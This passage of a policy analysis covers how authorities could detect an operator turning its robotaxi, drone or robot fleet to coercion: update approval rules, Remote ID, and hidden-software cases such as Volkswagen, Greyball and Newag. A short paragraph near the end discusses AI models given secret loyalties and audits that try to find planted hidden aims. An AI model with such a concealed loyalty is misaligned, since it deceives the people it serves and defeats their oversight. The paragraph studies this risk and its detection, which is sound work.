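| UN Regulation 185, once in force | The same | Also the data recorder in each car, and reports to the authority |
| United States | Nobody | Crash reports, and whatever version history the company keeps |
| China | The ministry, if the company filed it honestly | A dated filing in the ministry's hands |

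In principle, Regulation 156 would require the company to apply for a new approval before sending the instruction, because a timed stop in traffic would affect functions that the authority had approved. No authority would grant that approval. But the company decides whether an update affects the existing approval. If it described this one as a minor correction, the authority would probably not hear about it before Friday. China's ministry would receive the same false description and would have to rely on it unless it tested the software itself.

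Investigators would have a better chance of finding the instruction after the cars had stopped. They could compare a stopped car's software with the fingerprint in the register to establish which version it was running. A mismatch would show that the company had sent software it never declared. If the fingerprint matched, engineers would still have to find the instruction in the code, but they would know which version to search and who had approved it. Investigators in the United States could demand the same information, though no federal rule requires the company to keep a register like the one under Regulation 156. In either place, they would need to secure some cars quickly, before another update erased the instruction.

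The company might also avoid all of these rules by giving vehicles commands that don't require an update. Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change to its settings. New operating limits might therefore count, but a command to pull over or a dispatch order to a particular street would not. Approval rules protect better against new behaviour than against misuse of behaviour the authority has already approved.

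### Why authorities audit the process

Authorities check how a company makes its software, rather than the software itself, mainly for practical reasons. Makers send updates too often for an outside body to study each one. If an official had needed a month to review Tesla's camera fix, drivers would have had the fault for that month. Officials would also learn little from reading the software, because much of a self-driving car's behaviour comes from neural networks, whose numbers mean little to a human reader. An audit of the process also covers future updates. The 2026 UN rules rely even more on the maker's own safety management.

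The objection to process audits is that they work only if the company shares the authority's aims. An audit can expose a careless company that skips tests or loses track of versions. A company that meant to use its fleet against a city would control the engineers, the signing key and the register, and could still keep excellent records. Waymo's school-bus correction shows that even a company trying to fix a fault can approve an update that does not work. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the 2026 UN rules but called them a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

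Authorities could improve oversight of updates without reading every release. They could require the company to deposit a copy of each signed version with an outside body before sending it, and to program the cars to reject any update without that body's own signature. Nobody would need to examine the copy unless something went wrong, and urgent fixes would be delayed by only minutes. This would not stop an order to send a coercive update, but it would preserve evidence that the company could not alter, which might deter the people who had to sign the update. The signature check would also have to be somewhere the company could not remove it, perhaps on a separate chip.

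### Drones and humanoids

Vehicle law largely does not cover drones and humanoids, and it is unclear how it classifies even small delivery robots that use the street. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that a UN review found these delivery robots might need their own vehicle category.

In the EU, many of these machines come under the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital parts. It excludes cars that need type approval and aircraft certified under aviation law, but covers ordinary consumer drones. Since September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. The main duties, which include providing security updates, begin in December 2027. If an update changes a product's purpose or makes it less secure, the product may need a new assessment. For most products, the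 maker does this assessment itself.

The act requires that owners be able to postpone automatic security updates or turn them off, which gives them some protection against the maker. This helps a household that owns a humanoid robot, but it doesn't restrain an operator that owns its whole fleet. The act applies to products that companies put on the market, so it probably doesn't cover drones that a delivery company builds only for its own use.

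The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, covers robots that a company builds for its own use, but not aircraft. It requires a log of the safety software installed after a machine enters service. The log must go back five years, and national authorities can ask to see it. A company running warehouse robots or humanoids in Europe would then have to keep a record somewhat like a carmaker's, at least for safety software.

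The United States has no comparable general law on software updates to robots. A delivery drone company needs the FAA's permission to operate, but the maker of a small hobby drone doesn't need the agency to approve its software. The Federal Communications Commission restricts changes to some foreign-made devices on security grounds, but it has issued waivers so that owners can keep receiving updates.

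## Remote ID and drone traffic management as a public view of private fleets

In the United States, most drones must broadcast their identity and position throughout a flight, and anyone nearby can receive this signal, called Remote ID, with a suitable phone. It is the closest thing to a public record of what a company's machines are doing, and it could expose a drone that hovers over a councillor's house every evening. But the drone calculates its own position, and the company that flies it may also have written its software, so the broadcast position could be false.

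### What a drone broadcasts

FAA's *Part 89—Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) lists what a drone with built-in equipment must send:

- its serial number, or a "session ID" that the operator can use instead for privacy
- its latitude, longitude, altitude and velocity
- the position and altitude of the control station, which must match where the pilot is
- the time, and whether there is an emergency

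The drone sends a message at least once a second on unlicensed frequencies that phones can receive, typically by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The reported position must be within 100 feet of the true one 95% of the time. Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's position. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the rule exempts some drones that transmit ADS-B, the position signal that airliners use.

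Remote ID signals don't travel far. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (ASSURE, 2025), a study for the FAA by a group of universities, cites its receiver supplier's estimate of about 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) in towns and 7 (13 km) in open country. *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study* (McNabb, 2025) reports that reception was reliable only within one mile. As few as four receivers with a range of 5.6 km could cover an area the size of Waymo's Los Angeles service area, but at one mile it would take at least 39. Even 39 is not many for a large city, but the United States has no connected network of receivers, and a broadcast can't be checked later unless someone recorded it.

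### From a serial number to a name

Members of the public can see a drone's serial number but not its owner's name, which is in the FAA's registration database. Police have been slow to make use of that database. When GAO's *Drones* (2024) examined the matter, the local, state and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID, and the FAA had no date for releasing a tool that would let them look up owners. (GAO is the US Congress's audit office.)

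The FAA has since built the tool, called DiSCVR, and demonstrated it at a police conference in March 2026. An officer enters a serial or registration number, and DiSCVR searches the FAA's records of owners and flight permissions. According to the FAA, DiSCVR doesn't receive Remote ID signals, so somebody near the drone has to pick up the number first. Most police still have to send requests through an FAA agent or a partner of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). GAO's recommendation that DHS plan and release its own Remote ID app was still open in 2026, although DHS had expected to finish by August 2025.

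These delays matter because most flights in the ASSURE study lasted less than 35 minutes. An officer who has to ask an agent for a name may get it after the drone has landed. Such delays matter less with a delivery company, whose drones return to the same few sites.

Many drone owners have not fitted Remote ID equipment, or have not told the FAA that they have. In April 2025, 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed it. These figures come from registration records, although McNabb describes them as the shares of drones that were broadcasting. ASSURE's receivers could not detect drones that were not broadcasting, so the study cannot show how many there were. A large delivery company probably complies more often than a hobbyist, because it needs the FAA's permission to operate.

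### Broadcast or network

A drone can also identify itself over the internet. With network identification, it sends its position to a service supplier, usually over the mobile network, and the supplier passes the information on. People can then follow the flight from anywhere, and the supplier can keep a record of the whole route. But people watching the flight depend on the supplier for this information, and the supplier may belong to the company that flies the drone.

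The FAA proposed requiring both broadcast and network identification in 2019 and received about 53,000 comments. FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), the final rule, dropped the network requirement because of public opposition and technical problems. The agency argued that broadcasting was cheaper and less vulnerable to a widespread failure. Companies can still add network identification voluntarily, but a commercial drone group told GAO that the industry had little interest in developing it alongside the broadcast.

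One clear advantage of the FAA's choice for detecting coercion is that a resident can receive the signal without asking the company for anything. But someone must have a receiver nearby at the right time to pick it up.

### How companies share the sky

Two delivery companies that fly over the same suburb must keep their drones apart. Air traffic controllers do not direct each flight, so the companies coordinate through software, in what the industry calls drone traffic management:

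1. Before take-off, the operator's software divides the route into blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
2. A service supplier checks a shared index for other flights that need the same airspace at the same time.
3. If it finds one, it gets the details from that operator's supplier, and one of the operators changes its route or timing.
4. During the flight, the supplier checks that the drone stays inside its blocks and alerts the other suppliers if it leaves them.

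A drone company can act as its own supplier, as Wing does. The index helps suppliers find each other's flight plans, but it doesn't need to contain the reason for a flight. The FAA can ask for information but does not collect data on every flight. If a company sent a drone to watch a critic's house, its competitors' software might have a record of the occupied airspace before any public official knew about it.

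These arrangements will matter more once drones routinely fly beyond their pilots' sight. Most commercial operators now need an individual waiver for that, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, to replace these waivers. According to Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, it would set standards for operators, Remote ID and avoiding other aircraft, and would regulate the companies that supply traffic services. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* reports that drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from access-controlled sites with FAA-approved boundaries. Fixed sites would help outsiders see where a company's drones come from.

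The Part 108 rule was still not final at the start of December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing it since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, a senior transport official, had said the final version would be close to the proposal. The FAA has told GAO that the rule will provide a path to real-time network data on drones. It is unclear how much of that data the public will be able to see.

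Europe's rules go further. EU Regulation 2021/664, which has applied since January 2023, lets countries designate "U-space" airspace, where drone operators must use a certified service provider. The provider must authorise each flight and supply network identification, including the drone's position and the operator's registration number. Authorities and other providers can receive this information, and the public can receive the parts that the law treats as public. Residents might then be able to track a drone from home, but countries have been slow to designate U-space airspace.

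Britain has started with broadcast Remote ID. Most drones with the new UK class marks must use it from 1 January 2026, and most other camera drones weighing 100 grams or more must do so from 2028.

### One delivery flight

A drone leaves a shop's car park with a parcel and flies 8 km at 100 km/h. It sends nearly 300 messages on the outward trip, which takes just under five minutes. A neighbour under the middle of the route can follow it for about two minutes if she can receive signals from up to a mile away.

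| Question | Neighbour with a phone | Police officer who also has access to FAA records | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the drone? | Yes, while it is in range | The same | Yes |
| Who owns it? | Only a serial number or session ID | The registered owner, if there is a match | Yes |
| Where is the control station? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What is its route? | Only the part within range | The same, plus any airspace permission on file | The whole route and the destination |
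| What is it carrying? | No | No | Normally |
| Is it recording video? | No | No | Yes |
| Why is it flying, and who gave the order? | No | No | Yes |

A drone that the company sent to spy would broadcast the same kinds of information as one carrying a pizza, though its movements might suggest what it was doing. If the neighbour kept a log for a month, she could show that a drone had hovered over a union office on twelve evenings. She could use its serial number to show that it was the same aircraft each time, but this would be harder to prove if it broadcast changing session IDs instead. She could not show why it was there, and the company could say it was inspecting a roof.

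Remote ID cannot reveal that a company is denying people a service by withdrawing its drones. If a company grounded the drones that carry a clinic's blood supplies, there would be no flights to detect.

### When the operator stops transmitting

Under Part 89, a drone must be unable to take off without broadcasting Remote ID, and if the signal fails in flight, the pilot must land as soon as practicable. The maker must also design the drone so that it "reduces the ability of a person to tamper" with Remote ID. These rules are a stronger restraint on a customer who buys a drone than on a company such as Zipline or Wing, which develops its own.

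The FAA would get no automatic alert if the company did this, because the agency has no national network to receive Remote ID signals. The FAA also warns police that a search with no result does not mean a drone is flying unlawfully.

Finding the silent drone requires sensors that do not depend on its Remote ID broadcast. *Drone Remote Identification Based on Zadoff-Chu Sequences and Time-Frequency Images* (2025) mentions radar, cameras, microphones and receivers that analyse a drone's other radio signals. Radar works even if the drone transmits nothing, but a small drone's echo can look like a bird's, and buildings can block the signal. Radio receivers can pick up the control or video link, but a drone following a stored route may use neither. Cameras need a clear view, and microphones have a short range, especially in a noisy city.

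None of these sensors directly identifies the owner, but a delivery company's aircraft often has a distinctive shape, and an observer might follow it back to its base. Police would need legal authority to use some of the equipment, and separate powers to shoot down or jam the drone.

Remote ID makes these sensors more useful, because their operator can compare radar tracks with broadcasts and look for drones that aren't transmitting. This works only if few drones fail to transmit. Suppose radar detects 1,000 drones over a city in a week. If half of them don't transmit, the company's drone is one of about 500 that don't. If 99% transmit, it is one of about ten, and the police could investigate them all.

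### When the position is false

A company could also keep transmitting but give a false position. US rules do not require drones to authenticate their messages, according to *TBRD* (2025). The paper proposes that each message carry a code made with a secret key, which the drone would reveal shortly afterwards. Receivers could then use the key to check the earlier messages, and an impostor would learn it too late to forge them.

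This would make it harder for a stranger to impersonate a company's drone, and for the company to claim that a stranger had done so. But Dickerson, Guvenc and colleagues (2026) point out in *RSS-Based Verification of Drone Remote ID Position Claims with Unknown Transmit Power* that a drone with a valid key can sign a false position as easily as a true one.

They propose checking the position against the strength of the signal at several receivers. Ignoring random variation, their model gives the received power *r* as

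*r* = *β* − 10*γ* log₁₀ *d*

where *d* is the distance to the drone, *β* depends mainly on its transmitting power, and *γ* measures how fast the signal fades in those surroundings. If *γ* is 2, doubling the distance cuts the power by about 6 decibels. When the claimed position is true, the measured powers lie close to a straight line if someone plots them against the logarithm of the claimed distances. A false position usually spoils the line.

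Remote ID messages do not include the transmitting power, so the receivers have to estimate *β* and *γ* from the same measurements. If the drone claims to be very far away, all the claimed distances are nearly equal, and the estimates can account for much of the mismatch. Dickerson and colleagues prove that in some directions a drone can falsify its position by a very large distance without being detected by this kind of test. The most extreme claims would still be easy to spot, since a receiver in a town should not pick up a drone 100 km away. The test did considerably better than an older method at low false-alarm rates, but only in simulations, which assumed that the drone's transmitting power was fixed.

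### The pilots' objection

Many pilots object to broadcasting where they are standing, because an angry stranger could use the signal to find them. Companies object because a rival with enough receivers could map their routes and count their deliveries. Their customers could lose privacy too, since a neighbour who knows that a drone comes from a pharmacy can learn who is receiving medicine.

Defenders of the Remote ID rule usually reply that drones use shared airspace, and that the FAA's "digital license plate" reveals a number while the owner's name stays in a restricted database. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the rule from the drone retailer RaceDayQuads, finding that pilots generally cannot expect privacy about where their drones are during flight. Even after *Chatrie*, a rule about aircraft in flight is probably easier to defend than a search of phone location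 records.

The court's answer does not help a pilot confronted by an angry stranger. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds that regulators have not yet adopted a standard form of Remote ID that protects privacy well. A session ID hides the drone's serial number but not the pilot's position.

The objection is much stronger for a hobbyist alone in a field than for a company whose pilots work in a staffed control centre. Regulators could hide a hobbyist's exact position from the public while requiring large fleets to publish their routes after a delay. The delay would protect deliveries in progress, and the company could blur customers' addresses. But a company could leave a flight out, so someone would still have to compare the published routes with data from independent sensors.

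### Cars and humanoids

No country appears to require robotaxis or humanoids to broadcast a comparable public signal. A robotaxi has a number plate and usually a logo, so people can identify one they see, but they cannot check where the rest of the fleet is. Under California's SB 1246, local authorities will learn the cars' locations only during a system-wide failure. A humanoid may not have a number plate. The status beacons that Vermeer and colleagues propose would fill part of this gap, unless the operator falsified them.

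Cities have obtained more data from scooter companies. Los Angeles has required them to report where their scooters are and where trips begin and end. A city could require the same data from robotaxi companies where state law allows it, and would then notice if fifty empty cars were heading for one street. It would also hold a detailed record of where people travel, which the police might want.

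## Whether a secret conversion would be noticed

Remote ID cannot show whether a drone's operator is preparing something worse than surveillance. Forethought expects the authorities to notice large-scale preparations, at least today, and to shut down a private army before it can challenge a national one. It calls building a military force "slow and visible" because many people have to work on it for a long time. But it also thinks automation could replace the workers who would notice, because AI could design the weapons and robots could make them.

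A fleet operator already owns its machines, and the public is used to seeing them, so it only has to hide the change.

### A private arsenal in Japan

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made nerve gas at its compound near Mount Fuji in the early 1990s. It also tried to make rifles and bought a Russian military helicopter. Neighbours noticed a foul smell and complained in July 1994, and on 1 January 1995 a national newspaper reported that police had found traces of a nerve-gas by-product in the soil nearby. But police did not raid the compound until 22 March, two days after members released the gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

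So Forethought may be right that people would notice a private arsenal, but too confident that the authorities would act in time. A robot company could also explain suspicious activity more easily than Aum could, since it has ordinary reasons to buy machinery and test it behind fences.

### Three cases of hidden software

Software is easier to hide than a gas plant. The table shows how long hidden software ran in three companies' products or services before the public found out.

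| Case | Time before it became public | Scale | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's emissions software | About seven years, to September 2015 | About 11 million cars | University researchers, then US regulators |
| Uber's Greyball | About three years, to March 2017 | 17 rider accounts in Portland, Oregon; no worldwide total | Current and former employees, through a newspaper |
| Locks in Newag trains | At least two years, to December 2023 | 24 of about 30 trains examined | Security researchers working for a rival workshop |

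The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap in 2013 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment, without looking for fraud or reading any code. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. It confessed only after regulators refused to approve its next models. According to the statement of facts in its 2017 guilty plea, engineers had objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them, in substance, not to get caught.

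Uber used a tool called Greyball to evade city inspectors without changing any cars. It tagged the accounts of people it believed to be inspectors, then showed them cars that did not exist or cancelled their rides. A city investigation found that Uber used Greyball to refuse 29 ride requests from Portland's enforcement officers in December 2014. An inspector who couldn't get a ride might easily have blamed bad luck. Uber's lawyers had approved the tool, and 50 to 60 people at the company reportedly knew about it before four current and former employees told the New York Times.

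The trains made by the Polish manufacturer Newag are a closer parallel to a robot fleet, because the hidden software stopped them from running. They began failing after servicing as early as 2021, according to Hackaday's *Polish Train Manufacturer Threatens Hackers Who Unbricked Their Trains* (2023). RailTarget reports that more than half of the trains at the railway in Lower Silesia were out of service, and it had to change its timetable. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but its 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS, an independent workshop, faced penalties of several thousand złotys a day for the trains it could not return. It hired Dragon Sector, a group of hackers an employee had found online.

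iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* reports that Newag, the manufacturer, blamed repairs by the workshop SPS until trains that had never been there failed in the same way. Railway Supply describes similar failures in West Pomerania, in trains that had not yet been sent for repair. The hacking group Dragon Sector found that the control software disabled trains under certain conditions, such as a stay at a rival's workshop. The locks sometimes misfired, stopping trains full of passengers at an ordinary station. According to Woźniak in *Newag admits*, one train locked itself on fixed dates that matched an independent workshop's maintenance schedule for November 2021. Poland's national computer emergency team judged Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy.

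Newag denies that its source code contains locks. Newag (2025) says it cannot take responsibility for faults caused by hackers who interfered with the trains. But Woźniak points out that Newag states in its own lawsuit that Dragon Sector installed no modified software. This makes it hard to believe that Dragon Sector wrote the locks, though it doesn't prove who did.

### The Newag lawsuits

*Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for copyright infringement and defamation. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to hold the trial in private. Newag also sued in Gdańsk, and iFixit puts the claims at 6.45 million złotys in Warsaw and 5.1 million in Gdańsk, over $3 million in total. iFixit also reports that three more trains later locked and that Newag at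 first refused to unlock them.

Both suits were probably still undecided at the start of 2026. The accounts that Newag (2026) published in April list three court cases decided during 2025, none about the locks. But the list comes from a note on money set aside for claims, so it might omit suits that Newag itself brought.

Poland's competition authority opened a preliminary inquiry into the case on 6 December 2023, according to Rollingstock's *Newaggate antitrust and law enforcement authorities to investigate the case*. Prosecutors in Kraków were also investigating, but had charged nobody when they spoke to TVN24 for *Zagadkowe awarie pociągów. "Śledztwo pozostaje w biegu"*.

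### Why outsiders found it

Routine inspections didn't expose any of the three. Dragon Sector left the trains' software unchanged because a new version would have needed full recertification before the trains could legally run on public tracks. Under the same requirement, either the certifiers had missed the locks or someone had installed them without approval.

People discovered the Volkswagen and Newag software because they could observe its repeated effects. The cars polluted on every trip, and trains kept failing. An instruction for a fleet to stop next Friday has no effect until then, so an outsider who watched or measured the cars beforehand would find nothing wrong.

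Ownership also mattered, because Newag had sold its trains to railways, which could let someone else examine them. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a lawful buyer may decompile a program (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. Newag argues that this does not protect Dragon Sector, because the group unlocked the trains by changing stored settings and so corrected no error in the software. Woźniak compares this to saying that a mechanic who tightened one screw had no need to understand the engine. A robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet has no buyers who could ask for such an examination, so exposing a secret conversion would depend more on its employees.

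None of the three cases required violence, so they may be a poor guide to plans that do. An engineer who would help cheat an emissions test might refuse to help run people over, which would risk a much longer prison sentence. Plans for violence would therefore probably leak sooner. The cases are a better guide to blockades and stoppages, which employees might excuse as hard bargaining. Even there, they may understate how long secrets last, since nobody can count the hidden software that was never discovered.

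A company planning coercion also needs secrecy only until it makes its threat, which could be days instead of years.

### Traces of a physical conversion

A company that arms its machines leaves traces that a software change does not.

In the United States, buying commercial explosives requires a federal licence or permit, and dealers keep records of their sales. EU sellers must report suspicious purchases of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives. Buying from a black-market supplier would avoid these records, but the supplier could reveal the plan. US law also bans flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without FAA authorisation.

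Neighbours would hear gunfire and explosions from a test site. Rehearsals for ramming would be easier to disguise, because robotaxi companies already put dummies in front of their cars on private tracks. A witness would have to notice that the cars were hitting the dummies on purpose.

Mechanics, cleaners and charging contractors at depots see the machines every day. If altering one car took two hours, altering 1,000 would take 50 people a full working week. Five people could do it in ten weeks, but depot staff would then have more time to notice the altered cars. An unfamiliar box on a robotaxi might not look suspicious, because operators often fit new sensors and computers.

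An insurer might ask about stored explosives or a series of odd crashes. But insurers are a poor source of early warning. Policies generally exclude deliberate harm, so a company has no reason to tell its insurer about its plans. A large company may also insure itself, in which case no outside insurer would be asking.

A delivery company has no ordinary reason to recruit explosives handlers or pilots with combat experience, so job advertisements for them could reveal a secret conversion. People who took the jobs and then resigned could also reveal it.

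These traces are much less revealing at a company that also does defence work. A company such as Foundation, which wants to arm its humanoid robots, could have lawful reasons to buy weapons, rent a firing range and hire former soldiers. An inspector would have to work out which machines the weapons were for.

### Who would see it first

The table compares four conversions. The numbers of people are rough estimates for a large operator today.

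| Conversion | Hardware needed | People who must know | Likely first witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet-wide stop | None | 1–5 | The target, on receiving the threat, or passengers when the cars stop |
| Following a person | None, if the machines already have cameras | 1–5 | The person followed, a neighbour, or an employee who reads dispatch records |
| Ramming | None | 5–20, mostly engineers | An engineer or tester |
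| Arming | Weapons or explosives, and parts to attach them | 20 or more, including suppliers | A supplier or depot worker |

Someone who saw vehicles being armed or prepared for ramming might warn the police before anyone was hurt. People outside the company probably wouldn't notice preparations for a fleet-wide stop until the company made its threat or the cars stopped.

### Fewer people who know

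Suppose everyone who knows about a plan has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, whatever the others do. The chance that *n* people keep it secret for *t* years is then 0.99^(*nt*). This is 16% for 60 people over three years, roughly the situation at Uber, and 99.6% for five people over one month. Even if each of the five had a 50% chance of talking within a year, they would have a 75% chance of keeping the secret for the month.

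Real people talk to each other, and someone who received an order to kill might call the police that day. But the calculation suggests that a small group could already prepare a stoppage with little risk of exposure. Automation would matter more for arming the machines, which currently takes the most people.

Binder's examples suggest that automation has gone further in software than in physical work, so an executive might soon need fewer engineers to prepare a ramming attack. Robots cannot yet do all the work of a depot or weapons workshop. Even if they could, neighbours could still notice the conversion, and so could suppliers unless the company made all its materials itself.

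Forethought also worries about AI models with secret loyalties, which appear to serve their users but serve someone else. In a robot fleet, such a model could write or run the driving software. Forethought thinks planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model takes so much technical work today that someone would probably notice, but that automated AI research would make planting one easier. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, auditors often uncovered hidden aims that experimenters had planted in models, particularly when the auditors could examine a model's training data or inner workings, but no method was reliable.

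Automation could also create new evidence. Forethought suggests that AI companies log how their own staff use AI and review the logs for signs of tampering. An operator could do the same, though an executive who controlled the logs might be able to delete them.

### Protection for whistleblowers

American whistleblower law protects employees of robot companies unevenly. A 2012 federal law bars vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers from punishing employees who report safety defects or certain other violations. NHTSA can also pay a whistleblower 10–30% of the penalties it collects in a large case. In 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who reported engine faults. Waymo files recall reports as a manufacturer, so the law probably covers its engineers. It may not cover employees of a company that only operates cars it has bought.

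A separate law protects airline employees who report safety violations. It probably also covers employees of drone delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline, because these companies hold air carrier certificates. No comparable law specifically protects employees of companies that make humanoid robots, although general workplace law protects people who report hazards that threaten workers.

These whistleblower laws focus on safety, so they are more likely to protect an employee who reports a plan to ram something than one who reports a plan to block access or withdraw service. Parking working cars outside a courthouse, for example, may involve no safety defect. California's protection is broader and covers employees who tell the authorities about a suspected breach of any law, including extortion. But an employee who revealed a lawful plan to withdraw the fleet until a city dropped a fee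 might have no protection.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees and contractors who report breaches of EU law in fields that include product safety, transport safety and privacy. In some cases it also protects people who go public, for instance when the danger is imminent.

Outsiders like Dragon Sector get less help because they never worked for the company they exposed. Krzysztof Izdebski, a Polish lawyer, told Woźniak that Newag's suit might be an attempt to limit public debate. Even if Newag loses, the cost of defending such a case could discourage other researchers.

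### What an outside auditor could check

To expose a dishonest operator, an audit would have to examine more than the company's procedures. For AI models, Forethought wants independent auditors to see the training data, the model's inner workings and ideally the full history of changes to the code. If a company refuses, Forethought suggests giving an internal team full access and outsiders less. This compromise would be weak if the suspect were a robot company's chief executive, because the internal team would work for the suspect.

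The equivalent for a fleet would be access to its dispatch orders, fleet-wide commands and software releases, and unannounced visits to depots. Visits would be a good way to detect added hardware. If a company had armed 50 of its 1,000 cars, an inspector who examined 45 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one armed car.

Dispatch records would be more useful for detecting surveillance. An auditor could search them for empty cars that repeatedly passed the same address, and might spot the pattern before the person being watched did. The auditor would need a copy that the company could not edit.

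Companies rarely accept such scrutiny until they have been caught. Volkswagen agreed to three years under an independent monitor as part of its guilty plea, after the fraud had ended. An auditor who came before any wrongdoing could check how many people had to approve a fleet-wide stop and whether one executive could override them, but could not find an order that nobody had given yet.

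## Government limits on foreign-made vehicles, drones and robots

US officials already assume that whoever controls a machine's software controls the machine, at least when its maker is foreign. Since January 2025, they have restricted Chinese and Russian technology in cars, then new foreign-made drones, and then new foreign-made ground robots. They fear that a foreign government could use a maker's access to its machines to spy through them, take them over or switch them off. An American company could do the same with its own fleet, so the officials' evidence is relevant to domestic companies too.

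### Cars with Chinese or Russian technology

The Commerce Department announced its connected vehicle rule on 14 January 2025. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025), it restricts technology from companies with a "sufficient nexus" to China or Russia. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that this includes companies under either country's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction. The rule contains three prohibitions:

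- From model year 2027, a carmaker with such a nexus may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if it builds them there.
- From model year 2027, no carmaker may import or sell cars that contain connectivity or self-driving software from a company with such a nexus.
- From model year 2030, nobody may import connectivity hardware from such a company, or cars that contain it. For parts without a model year, the ban starts on 1 January 2029.

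Connectivity here means everything a car uses to communicate with the outside world, such as its mobile, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi modems.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* justifies the rule mainly on the grounds that Chinese and Russian law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence and security services. Either government could therefore force a carmaker or supplier to hand over data or provide remote access to cars in America, whether or not the company wanted to.

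The rule does not cover cars already on the road or vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed in 2024 to include trucks and buses, but left them out because their supply chains are complex and promised a separate rule soon. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, still described the separate rule in August as one Commerce intended to write.

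Enforcement relies heavily on what companies declare. According to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026), a company must file a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before it first imports or sells each model year of a car with covered software. In the declaration, the company certifies that it has investigated its suppliers and that the software has no Chinese or Russian nexus. It must keep the evidence in case the Bureau asks for it.

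A company can also ask for permission to do something the rule prohibits. Ford has asked to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, an SUV it builds in China, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The Bureau has given general permission for some lower-risk cases, such as cars imported temporarily for repair.

It is not always clear which companies the rule affects. The Chinese carmaker Geely owns both Polestar and Volvo. Polestar will stop selling cars in the United States from model year 2027, but Volvo has not faced a similar ban. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) infers that officials are looking at how each brand develops its technology rather than specifically at who owns it. But the Bureau explains that the rule also covers companies outside China that Chinese companies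 own and control, so Volvo may have obtained permission. Congress might make ownership matter more. Yu's *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (2026) reports that a bill would set ownership thresholds, which could affect carmakers with headquarters outside China.

### New drones and ground robots

Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. The FCC also keeps the Covered List of equipment that national security officials consider an unacceptable risk, and new models of that equipment cannot get approval. The FCC cannot add anything to the list on its own initiative and has to follow the officials' determinations (FCC, 2025).

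On 22 December 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones to its Covered List, along with critical components such as flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors. In a determination accompanying the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), US officials warn that foreign drones can be "disabled at will via software updates". They also raise the possibility of a maker under a foreign government's jurisdiction disabling fleets that American public safety agencies use, or "coordinating swarms of privately owned UAS for disruptive or coercive effect" (UAS, or uncrewed aircraft systems, are drones).

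On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the definition covers a machine that moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) with its docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote command. The definition includes humanoids, robot dogs, sidewalk delivery robots, mobile warehouse robots and many robot vacuum cleaners. It excludes fixed factory arms, medical robots and connected vehicles.

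According to the determination on robots quoted by the FCC (2026), hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" robots or use them to spy on Americans. A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that the government generally waives the domestic-parts test for off-the-shelf products.

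| | Connected cars | Drones | Ground robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules bar | Chinese and Russian connectivity technology and self-driving software, and connected cars from companies with a Chinese or Russian nexus | New foreign-made models and critical components | New foreign-produced models |
| Start | Software in model year 2027, hardware in model year 2030 | 22 December 2025 | 28 July 2026 |
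| What remains legal | Cars already on the road | Drones people already own, and sales of models the FCC had already approved | Robots people already own, and sales of models the FCC had already approved |
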